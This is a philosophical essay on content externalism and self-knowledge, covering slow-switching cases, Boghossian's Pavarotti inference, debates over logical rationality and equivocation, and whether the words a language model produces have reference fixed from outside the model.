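Most externalists concede that Sally lacks comparative knowledge of content. Boghossian argued in *Externalism and Inference* (1992) and *The Transparency of Mental Content* (1994) that this matters even if she still knows what she is thinking, because people need comparative knowledge to reason. If Sally cannot tell whether "water" means the same thing in both premises of an argument, she cannot tell whether the conclusion follows.

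Burge's self-verifying judgments do not help Sally here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* points out, they don't reveal whether one thought has the same content as an earlier thought in the same words. She can judge truly that she is thinking the first premise, and then that she is thinking the second, without knowing whether the two share a concept.

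### Transparency of content

Boghossian called the thesis at stake the transparency of content. According to it, a thinker can always tell by reflection whether two present thoughts use the same concept. In Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* (2015), he divides it into two independent claims:

- Transparency of sameness: if two of a person's occurrent thoughts use the same concept, and her introspection is working normally, she can know by introspection that they do.
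- Transparency of difference: if two of her occurrent thoughts use different concepts, and her introspection is working normally, she can know by introspection that they do.

In 1979, Saul Kripke described a failure of the transparency of sameness. A man hears the Polish pianist Paderewski in concert and comes to believe that Paderewski is a great pianist. Later he attends a rally for the Polish prime minister, who is also named Paderewski. He thinks no politician could be a great musician, so he concludes that this Paderewski is not a great pianist. The pianist and the prime minister are the same man. Some philosophers, called Millians after John Stuart Mill, hold that the meaning of a name is just the thing it names. If they are right, the man's two thoughts use the same concept and contradict each other, and he cannot discover this by reflection.

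Brian Loar showed in 1988 that externalists who are not Millians face the same problem. In his example, Paul grows up with a French nanny and learns the word "chat" from her without seeing a cat. He comes to believe that all chats have tails. Then he visits his English cousins, who own a Manx cat, and learns that not all cats have tails. Paul relies on other French speakers for what "chat" applies to, just as Burge's patient relies on doctors for "arthritis". So on Burge's account "chat" expresses Paul's concept of a cat, and Paul believes both that all cats have tails and that some do not. He would also refuse to draw valid inferences from what he believes about chats to conclusions about cats.

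### The Pavarotti inference

Boghossian's best-known example concerns the transparency of difference. Peter has undergone slow switches and now lives on Twin Earth. Boghossian assumes the addition reading, so Peter has both concepts without knowing it. Peter remembers something he learned on Earth about the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, and reasons:

1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
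3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

The general premise draws on Peter's present surroundings, while the premise about Pavarotti is a memory from Earth. If each premise uses the concept that goes with its source, this is what Peter thinks:

1. Whoever floats on twater gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

The conclusion does not follow, because the general premise covers only people who float on twater, and Pavarotti floated on water. Peter has committed a fallacy of equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. The error is harmless here, since water makes people wet too. *The transparency of mental content revisited* (Boghossian, 2010) gives another example, in which Peter recalls a lake on Earth while standing beside one on Twin Earth. He thinks that there was water in that lake and there is water in this one, so there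 is water in both. His premises are true, but his conclusion is false whichever of his two concepts it uses.

Logic textbooks give a different kind of example: the end of a thing is its perfection; death is the end of life; so death is the perfection of life. A careful reader can notice, without any new information, that "end" means a goal in one premise and a finish in the other. Peter could not find the fault in his argument by rereading it, because he uses one word for both liquids and believes that he has a single concept. To discover the equivocation, he would have to learn about his travels and about the difference between the liquids. Faria (2009), in *Unsafe reasoning*, doubts that he would even know where to start, since the two planets are otherwise exact duplicates and he has no evidence of the trip.

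In some versions of the story, Peter also equivocates on the name "Pavarotti", because he now listens to recordings by Twin Pavarotti. Boghossian explains in his *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"* (2014) why he cares more about "water". People already make allowances for beliefs about particular objects. A person might believe of the same apple both that it is wholesome and that it is not, without being irrational. An externalist could perhaps make the same allowance for names, but if she also made it for general terms, hardly any beliefs would be left by which to judge whether someone is rational.

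### Three claims that cannot all be true

Boghossian presents the problem as a paradox. Each of these claims is attractive, but any two of them imply that the remaining one is false:

- Logical Rationality: a rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Illogical Peter: Peter cannot avoid them by reflection alone.
- Rational Peter: Peter is fully rational.

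Peter seems rational because he lacks only information. A duplicate of Peter who had never left Earth and went through the same argument in the same words would be reasoning validly. In a 1992 passage that Faria quotes, Boghossian called it "implausible in the extreme" to say that two such people differ in their ability to reason.

Boghossian's case for Logical Rationality starts from the difference between lacking information and mishandling it. Suppose scientists secretly remove a woman's brain one night and keep it alive in a vat, feeding it experiences of an ordinary day. Most of her beliefs about her surroundings are now false, but she is not irrational, and she would be irrational if she suddenly decided that she was in a vat. So someone can handle information well and still have false beliefs.

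Rationality can't require avoiding all inconsistency either. Someone who knows no chemistry might rationally believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O does not, even though these beliefs can't both be true, but it would be irrational to believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that water does not. Boghossian explains the difference by saying that a person can discover an outright contradiction by reflection. If discovering one sometimes took evidence about the outside world, people could contradict themselves merely because they lacked information, and their mistake would be of the same kind as that of the person who knows no chemistry.

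The logician Gottlob Frege counted concepts in a way that guarantees a rational person never contradicts herself in simple cases. If she could accept that water boils and deny that H2O boils, then on his view "water" and "H2O" express different senses. Externalists count concepts partly by their causes in the outside world, so they have no such guarantee.

### Replies on which Peter does not equivocate

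Tye rejected Illogical Peter in 1998 by accepting the replacement reading, on which Peter's word means twater in both premises. His argument is then valid, and its only fault is a false premise, since Pavarotti never floated on twater. Boghossian thinks this gets Peter's concepts wrong, because if Peter remembers looking out over a lake on Earth, it is natural to say he is thinking about water.

Stephen Schiffer proposed another way to make the argument valid in 1992, and Burge developed it in 1998. On their view, Peter has both concepts, but within a single piece of reasoning, later uses of "water" take their content from earlier ones, as a pronoun does from its antecedent. If Peter begins with his memory of Pavarotti, preservative memory supplies the concept of water, and "water" in the general premise then has the same content.

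This makes the content of the argument depend on the order in which Peter thinks of his premises, as Jessica Brown pointed out in 2004. The table compares the results.

| Interpretation | General premise | Premise about Pavarotti | Valid? | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each premise keeps its own concept | Twater | Water | No | Both true |
| Burge, with the memory first | Water | Water | Yes | Both true |
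| Burge, with the general premise first | Twater | Twater | Yes | Memory false |
| Tye | Twater | Twater | Yes | Memory false |

Boghossian rejects Burge's reply because of this dependence on order. In *Dangerous Liaisons*, de Sá Pereira (2019) adds that an argument with true premises cannot be the same as one with a false premise. On Burge's account, then, Peter never equivocates, but he does not know which argument he is giving.

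Burge could answer that order matters for pronouns too, and nobody finds that strange. But someone who says "he" normally means to refer back to a person already mentioned, whereas Peter may have formed his two beliefs years apart and only now brought them together. Faria gives an example that is awkward for Burge's account. A man on Twin Earth recalls that he enjoyed playing in water as a child, sees that his glass is full of water, and concludes that it holds the liquid he used to play in. On Burge's account, his remark that the glass is full of water is false, because "water" there refers to H2O, but it would have been true if he had made it without thinking of his childhood.

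Robert Stalnaker gave a more radical reply in 2008. He denied that there is a fact about what Peter is thinking apart from the purposes of the person describing him. We describe people's thoughts to explain what they do, and we can usually find a description on which they reason sensibly. Boghossian objects that the describer's purposes are themselves mental states with content. If their content depended on another describer, and so on, nothing would settle what anyone thought. So at least some contents must be independent of any describer.

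The replies from Schiffer, Burge and Tye do not solve the cases of Paul or Kripke's concertgoer. Paul's problem is that he mistakes one concept for two. Preservative memory would keep both of his beliefs about cats unchanged, so they would still contradict each other.

### Logical luck

Roy Sorensen and Faria accept that Peter equivocates and deny that he is fully rational. They compare his case with moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel brought to philosophers' attention in 1976. If two reckless drivers run a red light and only one hits a child, most people judge them differently, even though they drove in the same way. Sorensen argued in 1998 that reasoning is open to luck in a similar way. Peter and his duplicate on Earth go through the same steps, but only the duplicate is lucky enough to reason validly.

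Faria prefers an example without space travel. He stops to pet a friendly golden retriever in his neighbor's yard. A few days later he sees a golden retriever there that ignores him and runs around barking. He concludes that some dog in the neighborhood is both friendly and restless. But his neighbor breeds golden retrievers, and he has seen two dogs from the same litter, neither of which is both. He thought his reasoning had the form "*a* is F; *a* is G; so something is both F and G", but the premises were about different dogs.

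Faria knew that his neighbor was a breeder, so he ought to have considered that there might be two dogs. He distinguishes this inexcusable ignorance from the excusable kind and complains that slow-switching stories have made the distinction hard to see, because their victims have no way of discovering their mistake. This is a useful correction, but it counts against using Peter as an example of imperfect rationality, because by Faria's own account Peter's ignorance is as excusable as ignorance can be. We can say that Peter was unlucky and that his argument was invalid without thinking less of him as a reasoner.

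Sorensen tried to soften the result by distinguishing intrinsic equivocation, like the textbook argument about death, from extrinsic equivocation. Someone equivocates extrinsically if she says "here it is hot" in one town and "here it is humid" in another, then concludes that here it is hot and humid. Sorensen thought such mistakes were no special problem for externalism, since internalists have to admit them too. De Sá Pereira replies that "water" means something different on each planet, whereas "here" has a constant meaning that picks out different places. He also doubts that the distinction between the two kinds of equivocation is sharp. Suppose that "end" means only a goal in one community and only a finish in another. Someone who moved between them without noticing the difference would be unable to detect even the textbook fallacy about death.

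In 2019 de Sá Pereira sided with Sorensen and Faria. He held that Peter is blameless from his own point of view, but that we should also judge reasoning from a social point of view, from which Peter's argument is invalid. De Sa Pereira (2024) is more forgiving in *The Role of Externalism in Unsafe but Rational Reasoning*, where he argues that reasoning is unsafe, because it depends on the environment, but that unlucky reasoners are still rational. He imagines a three-year-old whose mother comforts him on Monday and whose nanny comforts him on Friday. The child takes the nanny for his mother and concludes that Mommy loves him. De Sa Pereira says it would be absurd to accuse the child of a fallacy, so we should credit him with the tacit and false premise that the nanny is Mommy.

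### Can Peter be rational and commit simple fallacies?

Mark Sainsbury and Tye rejected Logical Rationality in *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012). They hold that a concept's origin makes it the concept it is, so they accept that people cannot always tell their concepts apart. They compare Peter to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs, that Rudolph is a reindeer, and that Rudolph therefore has four legs. The listener doesn't know that the second "Rudolph" refers to a human being. The argument is invalid, but if the listener has good reason to think that the name refers to only one individual, he is rational to accept the conclusion.

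If Peter is like this listener, he must in some sense assume that his concepts are the same. Boghossian rejects the simplest account of this assumption, which is that Peter relies on a tacit premise, "twater is water". That premise would make his argument valid and his mistake an ordinary mistake of fact. But Boghossian argues that Peter could think that twater is water only by accident, because he does not know that he has two concepts to connect. If he did think it, he would take himself to be thinking that water is water. He would also see no reason to add the premise, because it seems obvious to him that he is talking about the same stuff throughout.

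Boghossian found the first of these points interesting in its own right. Someone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond, even though the question is silly. Peter supposedly has the concepts of water and twater, but he cannot deliberately ask whether water is twater. Either people can have two concepts without being able to combine them in a thought, or Peter does not really have both, and Boghossian left open which is true.

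Another problem is the threat of a regress, which Faria credits to John Campbell. If Peter's argument needs a premise to connect its two uses of "water", that premise will use "water" too. It will help only if its uses of the word match those in the original premises, which seems to require further premises, and so on without end. Parent has replied that the regress may be harmless, and may even correctly describe what Peter takes for granted.

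Stalnaker's version of the suggestion does not require Peter to have the thought at all. He imagines John, who sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another in a harbor and takes them for parts of a single ship. John reasons that this ship is an aircraft carrier and this ship is British, so there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbor. Stalnaker says that John presupposes that this ship is that one, simply because he has not considered that they might be different. The premise is part of our description of John's reasoning, and he need not have it in mind.

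Boghossian replies that we cannot credit people with whatever premises would make their arguments valid, since some people do reason badly. It seems fair to credit John with this premise because he would understand at once if someone told him there were two ships. Peter would first need lessons in chemistry and the philosophy of language. It is not enough that he would understand eventually. A mathematician who gives an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not presuppose the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, on which it depends, just because she would accept the conjecture after enough teaching.

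As Boghossian reconstructs their view, Sainsbury and Tye suggested that a rational belief about one's thoughts can make up for a fallacy in them. Peter might believe that he expresses the same concept by "water" in both premises. But to believe this he needs a language and the concept of a concept, and many people who could be in his position, such as small children, have never had such a belief. It is also unclear what would make the belief rational. Sainsbury and Tye cannot require that Peter reached it without fallacies, because they have given up that requirement. If they instead require a further rational belief about how he reached it, they must explain what makes that belief rational too.

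In a postscript to the paperback edition, Sainsbury and Tye conceded that no belief of either kind would work. They said instead that Peter *treats* his two uses of "water" as uses of one concept, without believing anything about them. For example, he would happily replace the premise about Pavarotti with "Pavarotti once floated on it". He also doesn't have to rule out that he has undergone a switch. He can rationally fail to believe that he has moved between planets, just as a reader can rationally fail to believe that her book is about to explode.

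Boghossian has some sympathy with this, because he thinks that all inference involves taking one's premises to support one's conclusion. But he objects that people can treat their thoughts as consistent without being entitled to. He recalls a television pundit who praised self-reliance by saying that he had been on welfare and food stamps and nobody had helped him. The remark presumably seemed fine to the pundit, but he was not justified in making it. Boghossian says it would beg the question to answer that the pundit could have noticed his contradiction while Peter could not have noticed his equivocation, because the dispute is about whether it makes sense for sameness and difference of concepts to be hidden from reflection. He does not claim to have shown that it makes no sense, and he ends the chapter by saying that it is not yet clear whether anyone has made sense of it. Sainsbury and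 Tye's reply, *Counting concepts* (2015), appears in the same volume.

### The cheapest reply

If Burge denies that Peter equivocates, he has to accept that the order of Peter's premises affects their content, and he still has to account for Paul's beliefs about cats. He might say that Paul is rational even though Paul cannot discover the contradiction by reflection. But then Burge has given up Logical Rationality, and he could have said the same about Peter from the start.

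If we deny that Peter is fully rational, we can keep Logical Rationality as it stands. But we would still want a word for the quality that Peter and his duplicate on Earth share and the pundit lacks. Most people would call that quality rationality, so this reply may be just a decision about how to use the word "rationality".

Weakening Logical Rationality seems to give up the least. *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning* (Struble 2012) proposes that content is translucent rather than transparent, meaning that in any normal situation a rational person can avoid equivocation by reason alone. Only very abnormal mistakes about which things are which, like Peter's, lead a rational person to equivocate. On this view, Logical Rationality is true of nearly everyone nearly all the time, which would explain why it is so attractive.

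I think a defender of this view can at least partly answer Boghossian's point about the pundit. Her claim that two concepts can differ without the thinker being able to tell is supported by Putnam's and Burge's arguments, which are not about rationality. But she still has to explain what Peter is doing right. Boghossian describes one candidate, a narrow, "syntactic" kind of validity that depends on the pattern of a person's thoughts and not on what they are about. Peter's argument is valid in this sense. Boghossian offers this to internalists, but an externalist could also use it to assess how well people reason, while still holding that their surroundings help determine what they are reasoning about. The proposal is harder to apply to Kripke's concertgoer, who uses a single name. To count him as rational, we would have to say that he keeps two mental files on Paderewski under the same label,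 an idea that François Recanati has developed.

Internalists may need a reply as well. Manuel Pérez Otero has argued that the problem challenges every theory of content, and Boghossian agrees, though he rejects Pérez Otero's claim that externalists are better placed to solve it. De Sá Pereira gives an example that involves no switch between planets. Someone sees a yellow cube and thinks of it as "that cube". Later she sees another just like it in the same place and thinks of it in the same way. He doubts that she could tell by introspection whether she had formed one concept or two, even if internalism were true. Boghossian could treat the cubes as he treats the apple, so the example is not decisive, but it suggests that transparency is less secure than it seemed.

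### Knowing that a form is valid

Peter's mistake does not show that he is ignorant of logic. He knows that any argument of the following form is valid:

*Whoever is F is G. This person is F. So this person is G.*

He can know this a priori, and he does not lose the knowledge by moving to another planet. But he does not know that his own reasoning about Pavarotti has this form, because the form requires the same concept in both places marked F, and his reasoning has a different concept in each.

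Faria makes the same distinction. He says that judgments about the validity of elementary forms are a priori if anything is, but that a particular inference has such a form only if certain empirical conditions hold. If Laura is Canadian and Laura is blonde, it follows that Laura is a blonde Canadian, provided that there is only one Laura. In 1992 Boghossian wrote that externalism conflicts with the traditional view that people can detect a priori whether their inferences are valid. He is right about particular inferences if externalists accept the addition reading, but it does not follow that anyone needs experience to know which forms are valid.

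Someone in stable surroundings can reason well without being able to detect a change of concept. Faria allows that people may be entitled to presuppose that their words have kept their meaning, and that this entitlement may even be a priori, although only experience could show that the presupposition is true. She can then rely on her inferences without checking them first, much as she relies on her memory in a long calculation. Struble expects such trust to fail only in very abnormal situations, but Boghossian, like Ludlow, thinks that ordinary moves between communities can cause switches. If Burge is right about words like "arthritis", Boghossian says, people acquire pairs of concepts like Peter's all the time.

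## How often people undergo slow switches

Boghossian says in a footnote that people "drift back and forth between different communities" with different linguistic norms without realizing it, so a slow switch doesn't require travel to another planet.

If such moves are common, slow switching is much harder to dismiss as science fiction. Ludlow compared slow switching to counterfeit money in 1995, and Keith Butler developed the comparison in 1997. If counterfeit coins are in general circulation, a person may not know that the coin in her hand is real, even if every coin in her purse is genuine. As Jackman explains their reasoning, if concepts switch often enough, a twin thought is a relevant alternative even for a concept that has never switched. The discrimination argument would then apply even to people who have spent their whole lives in one town.

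This argument goes a little too far. Counterfeit dimes are a reason to worry about dimes but not about ten-dollar bills. Similarly, if some vegetables have different names abroad, that does not make it likely that "seven" or "mother" means something different there. At most, the argument applies to words whose meaning varies between groups that a person might easily move between, though Ludlow thought there were plenty of these.

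### Vegetables, philosophers and large numbers

Ludlow's best-known example is that British and American English swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive". (He wrote "arugula", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy corrects to "endive".) The British use "chicory" for a pale, tightly packed head that Americans call endive, and "endive" for curly leaves that Americans often call chicory.

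*Content Externalism and the Problem of Self-Knowledge* illustrates the point with Biff, whose job repeatedly sends him from one country to the other for months at a time. Biff worries about his health and thinks he should eat some chicory, but he has never learned exactly what chicory is. He understands the word about as well as Burge's patient understood "arthritis". So on Burge's view, the people around Biff help determine which vegetable he is thinking about, and his thoughts may change as he moves between the countries.

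One of the two vegetables is a pale head and the other is a bunch of curly leaves, so they don't look much alike, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as identical to the untrained eye. The example works better for Biff, who knows chicory mainly from hearing people talk about it, than it would for a keen cook.

Ludlow's other main example is "pragmatism", which different philosophical circles use for different but superficially similar theses. In another version of the example, philosophers use "pragmatists" for thinkers like Charles Peirce and William James, while everyone else uses it for people who care more about what works than about ideals. This version is less convincing because most people who know the philosophers' sense also know the everyday one, so they are no more confused than someone who knows that "bank" has two meanings.

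The word "billion" is a better example. The French mathematician Nicolas Chuquet used an early form of it in 1484 for a million million, or 10^12. Some French writers later used it for a thousand million, or 10^9. Americans adopted the smaller number, while the British kept the larger one well into the twentieth century. In 1974 Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that his ministers would use the American sense, and the older British sense has since become rare.

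*Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) uses this difference to construct an equivocation like Peter's that doesn't involve space travel. Suzy grew up partly in the United States and partly in Australia, at a time when Australians used the larger number. She does not know exactly how many a billion is, and in each country she means whatever people there mean. One summer she reads in an Australian newspaper that the US national debt is $13 billion. That winter, in America, she reads that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. Both statements are true, but she wrongly concludes that Gates could pay off the debt, which is about 245 times his fortune.

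If Australians had used the smaller number, the newspaper would have been wrong about the debt and Suzy's reasoning would have been valid, even if nothing in her head had been different. She is more to blame than Peter because she could have found her mistake by looking in a dictionary.

Butler tried to show that switches are common even without differences between linguistic communities. Suppose a brand of cola has slightly different recipes in Europe and America, and only experts can taste the difference. Butler argued that someone who has spent years drinking it in both places would have acquired two concepts without knowing it. He thought the same could happen with beers, pizzas and flowers.

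Jackman replies that a brand name does not pick out a chemical kind. A rival's exact copy would not be the same brand of cola, and the European version is the same brand despite its different recipe. A switch would occur only if an unrelated European company had happened to choose the same name, which must be rare. Jackman thinks similar replies will work for Butler's other examples. Flowers don't belong to brands, but we can say that "rose" covers every variety, so meeting a new one doesn't give anyone a second concept.

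### Whether the examples are slow switches

A woman who goes from a philosophy seminar to a pub within an hour has switched communities quickly. Externalists usually hold that quick switches don't change a person's concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a reply to Ludlow. It is a good reply to the claim that the woman's concept of pragmatism changes between the seminar and the pub.

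But she may have belonged to both groups for years, long enough to acquire a concept from each, and on the addition reading she would have kept both. Her walk would not change which concepts she has, though it might affect which one she uses. Ludlow's argument is therefore more plausible on the addition reading. On the replacement reading, someone who moved back and forth every day would never stay anywhere long enough to lose her old concept.

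Jackman thinks that if people move often, the reference of their word would probably become indeterminate. He bases this on Gareth Evans's 1973 argument that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it. If a person's information about "chicory" comes about equally from two vegetables, neither is dominant. She would be confused, but she would not have a definite thought that she could mistake for another.

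It is also unclear whether a traveller adopts the standards of her new community. Butler imagined an American who stays in Britain for a long time, assumes that "chicory" means the same there as in America, and defers to British experts about what it applies to. He concluded that she undergoes a slow switch. Jackman answers that her willingness to defer is not enough to change her concept if she would defer only because she doesn't know that British usage is different. Her concept might change if she talked about chicory often in England and stopped talking about it in America.

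Jessica Brown argued in 2004 that everyday slow switches must be uncommon. *Content Externalism and the Problem of Self-Knowledge* reports her three conditions for such a switch. The person must move slowly between communities that define the same word differently, be unaware of the difference, and be competent with the word in both places. Brown thought that if many people met these conditions, the communities would eventually settle on a single meaning. The thesis replies that Britain and America may one day agree on what "chicory" means, but have not yet. The history of "billion" supports both views, since the two countries settled on one meaning, but only after using different ones for generations.

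Brown's argument also seems to require that many people are confused about the *same* word, whereas Ludlow's requires only that most people are confused about some word or other. A few hundred travellers who are wrong about "chicory" will not change how either country uses the word, and a few hundred others may be wrong about another word.

### Differences of meaning and differences of belief

Two groups can say different things about pragmatism without meaning different things by the word. Burge's patient and his doctor shared the concept of arthritis although they disagreed about the disease, and two philosophical circles may share the concept of pragmatism in the same way. If both circles accept that the writings of Peirce and James settle what pragmatism is, and each tries to prove the other wrong, they probably have rival beliefs about one doctrine. A student who moved from one circle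 to the other might then change her beliefs about pragmatism but keep the same concept.

British and American speakers clearly mean different things by "chicory". A British shopper who learned how Americans use the word would not think the Americans were mistaken about a vegetable. Similarly, British and American accountants who used "billion" for different numbers were not disagreeing about arithmetic.

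On Burge's externalism, a community can affect what its members think, but people with very different beliefs can still share a concept. Jackman notes that philosophers have counted this as an advantage of the view. How often people switch on this view therefore depends on how small a group can set its own standard for a word. If every university department can, people switch constantly. If people mostly defer to English speakers in general, or to experts whom everyone recognizes, they switch only when they move between large and fairly separate communities, as with "chicory" and "billion". For switches to be as common as Boghossian suggests, small groups would have to set their own standards too, and "pragmatism" is weak evidence that they do.

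### Warfield and Ludlow in 1997

Warfield replied in 1997 that however common switches are in our world, their frequency cannot show that externalism and self-knowledge are incompatible in principle. *Content Externalism and the Problem of Self-Knowledge* calls this reply "a considerable retreat", since externalists presumably want people in the actual world to know what they are thinking. That is slightly unfair, because Warfield's original paper was already about compatibility. But his reply gives Biff no reason to think he knows his own thoughts, and Ludlow answered the same year that losing self-knowledge in our world would be bad enough.

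Externalists have a better answer about present thoughts. The thesis applies Falvey and Owens's defense of Sally to Biff. On this account, he can know what he is thinking no matter how often he moves.

The frequency of switches still matters for comparative knowledge. Biff does not know whether he means the same by "chicory" as he did last spring, and Suzy does not know that her two beliefs about billions involve different numbers. Such knowledge depends on being in no danger of a switch, so the more common switches are, the fewer words an ordinary person knows she still uses with the same meaning.

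### When a switch is complete

Counting slow switches requires a way to tell when one has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no externalist has discussed this at length, the main exceptions being Heal and Goldberg. Under Heal's test, a switch is complete once the person uses remembered samples from the new surroundings as the standard for the word. Goldberg interprets people by their present surroundings unless one of his conditions overrides this default.

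Suppose Ellen, an American, has lived in London for ten years and has never noticed that the British use "chicory" differently. We could apply Heal's test by asking her what chicory is and seeing which examples she gives. If she has hardly eaten any since she moved, she may mention the curly leaves her aunt used to grow in Ohio. In that case the switch is not complete, and another ten years might not complete it.

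If Ellen has bought chicory in London every week, her examples will mostly be pale heads, and she has probably noticed that they look nothing like what her aunt grew. She may have realized that the British use the word for something else, in which case she has noticed the switch. Or she may have decided that chicory comes in two forms, and so confused two vegetables as Heal thinks Sally confuses two liquids. Either way, it is hard to see how Ellen could complete the switch by Heal's test without noticing anything, whereas Sally could because water and twater look the same.

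Goldberg's guidelines interpret Ellen's word differently in different sentences. She is not a recent arrival, so by default her word refers to the pale heads. This seems right when she looks at a London menu and says, "I'll have the chicory." But when she says, "My aunt grew chicory behind the house," she means to report something that happened in Ohio. And when she says that chicory is easy to grow, her only grounds are that her aunt grew it easily. In these two cases her word refers to the curly leaves, provided she would reject the British interpretation if someone told her about the difference. She probably would, since she is unlikely to say that her aunt grew the pale kind.

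Ellen therefore seems to have two concepts, as the addition reading says, and she can equivocate between them. She might reason that chicory is easy to grow, that the restaurant charges a lot for chicory, and that it therefore charges a lot for something easy to grow. In fact, growers have to force the pale heads in the dark, which takes a lot of work.

There is some reason to be cautious about using what people would say once told as evidence of what they meant. Ellen might decide on the spot to use the word as the British do. Her answer would then show what she will mean, not what she meant before. Burge also held that his patient's concept did not depend on how the patient would respond to correction, so a follower of Burge should not treat Ellen's response as decisive. The test is least useful for Sally. Ellen can say that she meant the curly one, but Sally remembers nothing about the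 liquid of her childhood that would distinguish it from the one in her glass.

Heal's test does not apply to "billion", because nobody identifies a billion by comparing it with remembered samples. Goldberg's default does apply, but it makes no difference if Ellen moved to London ten years ago, because both countries already used "billion" for the smaller number. If she had moved in 1960 and relied on British newspapers and experts, her "billion" would, under that default, have meant the larger number by 1970. Some years after Wilson's announcement it would have meant the smaller one again, although she had not left London.

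## Whether a language model's words have meanings fixed from outside

Ellen's word "billion" could change its meaning while she stayed in London because she relied on British newspapers and experts. Language models also produce the word "billion", and their training text includes many newspapers. But a model can undergo something like a slow switch only if its words have meanings and those meanings depend on something outside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether either condition holds.

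They also ask different questions. In a footnote, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) separates producing words that have content, having internal states that have content, and understanding words. Most of the dispute is about the words in the output, not about whether the model itself refers to things. These are separate issues because a speaker can refer to something other than what her words refer to. A man who sees Smith in the distance, takes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking leaves" is talking about Smith, though his word "Jones" still refers to Jones.

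### The history of a word

Suppose some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The trail doesn't mean anything, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt these cases from Putnam to ask whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the message.

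Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of the word's natural history, meaning the causal links between a community's use of a word and the thing it names. Luke's knowledge can't explain the reference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. If a model trained on the same sentence belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen count the ordinary way models converse as some evidence that models belong, but not as conclusive evidence.

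Mandelkern and Linzen challenge the argument that a system trained only on text cannot connect words with the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a system to an octopus that learns to imitate English conversation by eavesdropping, without ever having been on land or come across a coconut. Mandelkern and Linzen answer with the example of Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with others is through text on a screen. If he learned to write fluently, most people would say that he had joined our community and could refer to Peano. This is a good reply to the claim that reference requires seeing or touching things. But Izzy also wants to get out and tries to tell people so, and a skeptic can say that his words are meaningful because he has such intentions.

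On this view, training that only made a model say false things about water would not change what "water" refers to, just as Luke's error does not change what "Peano" refers to. For the reference to change, the model would have to join a community whose use of the word traces back to something other than water. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate. "Chicory" is an obvious candidate, since the training text presumably includes both British and American recipes.

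Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another but can omit other things the outcome required. A driver's love of the sea may explain why she went to the coast rather than the mountains, but she also needed a working car. Similarly, the presence of H2O in the history of "water" might explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, without explaining why it refers to anything. If so, a model's output could share the history of our words and still lack whatever else reference requires. Ostertag concludes that Mandelkern and Linzen's quick argument fails, though models' words might still refer for some other reason.

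### Training in place of intention

Kripke's account of how names pass from speaker to speaker includes a condition that seems to exclude language models. A person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing that the person she heard it from used it for. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it does not refer to the emperor.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no intentions and argues that their words can refer anyway. Once people have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically, so for these later uses to refer, it is enough that they do not decide to use the name differently. A model satisfies this condition trivially. When someone first picks up a name, something must ensure that she will go on using it as others do. In people this is usually an intention, but Koch thinks that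 a language model's design can ensure it too, because pre-training makes the model apply words as they are used in the training text. He admits that this is a contingent fact about current models, since developers could train a system to depart from human usage.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is a reply to Koch's paper, which was published in *Philosophy of AI*. Its main objection is that training uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. It compares this to counting the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books, which would not make someone part of a conversation with Kant. The comparison is not quite fair, because counting words does not lead anyone to use them, whereas training produces a system that uses them much as the original writers did. The reply also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works. According to ChatGPT output printed in an appendix, these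 descriptions reproduce published documents and do not come from introspection.

According to the reply, a system's output refers to things because of what its designers meant the system to do. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" states a temperature because someone designed it to, though the thermostat intends nothing. If an exact duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, on this view it would state nothing.

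On the reply's view, "water" in the retrained model's output would refer to twater only if the designers' purposes changed, or if their purpose was all along to follow whatever usage the model was trained on. On Koch's view, the model would have to pick up the word again from texts that use it for twater. But Kripke's picture leaves open what happens when the same system picks up the same word twice. A person who knows two men called "Napoleon" can keep them apart by intending one or the other, and Koch assumes that models cannot do this. He also argues that models' words refer on theories like Evans's, which allow for unintended changes of reference.

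### Externalism without human speakers

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that existing versions of externalism are too closely tied to human practices, such as introducing words by pointing at things and picking up words from others with the intention of using them the same way. Cappelen and Dever propose to describe what these practices achieve in more general terms, and then look for something in an AI system's history that achieves the same.

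Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses borrowers. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusts the program until its verdicts match the labels. They suggest that this anchors its output to the property of being high risk, as a naming ceremony anchors a name to a baby. If a programmer wrongly labels three people "high risk", it is hard to say whether the program is anchored to being high risk or to being either high risk or one of those three. Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives the program's users the most knowledge.

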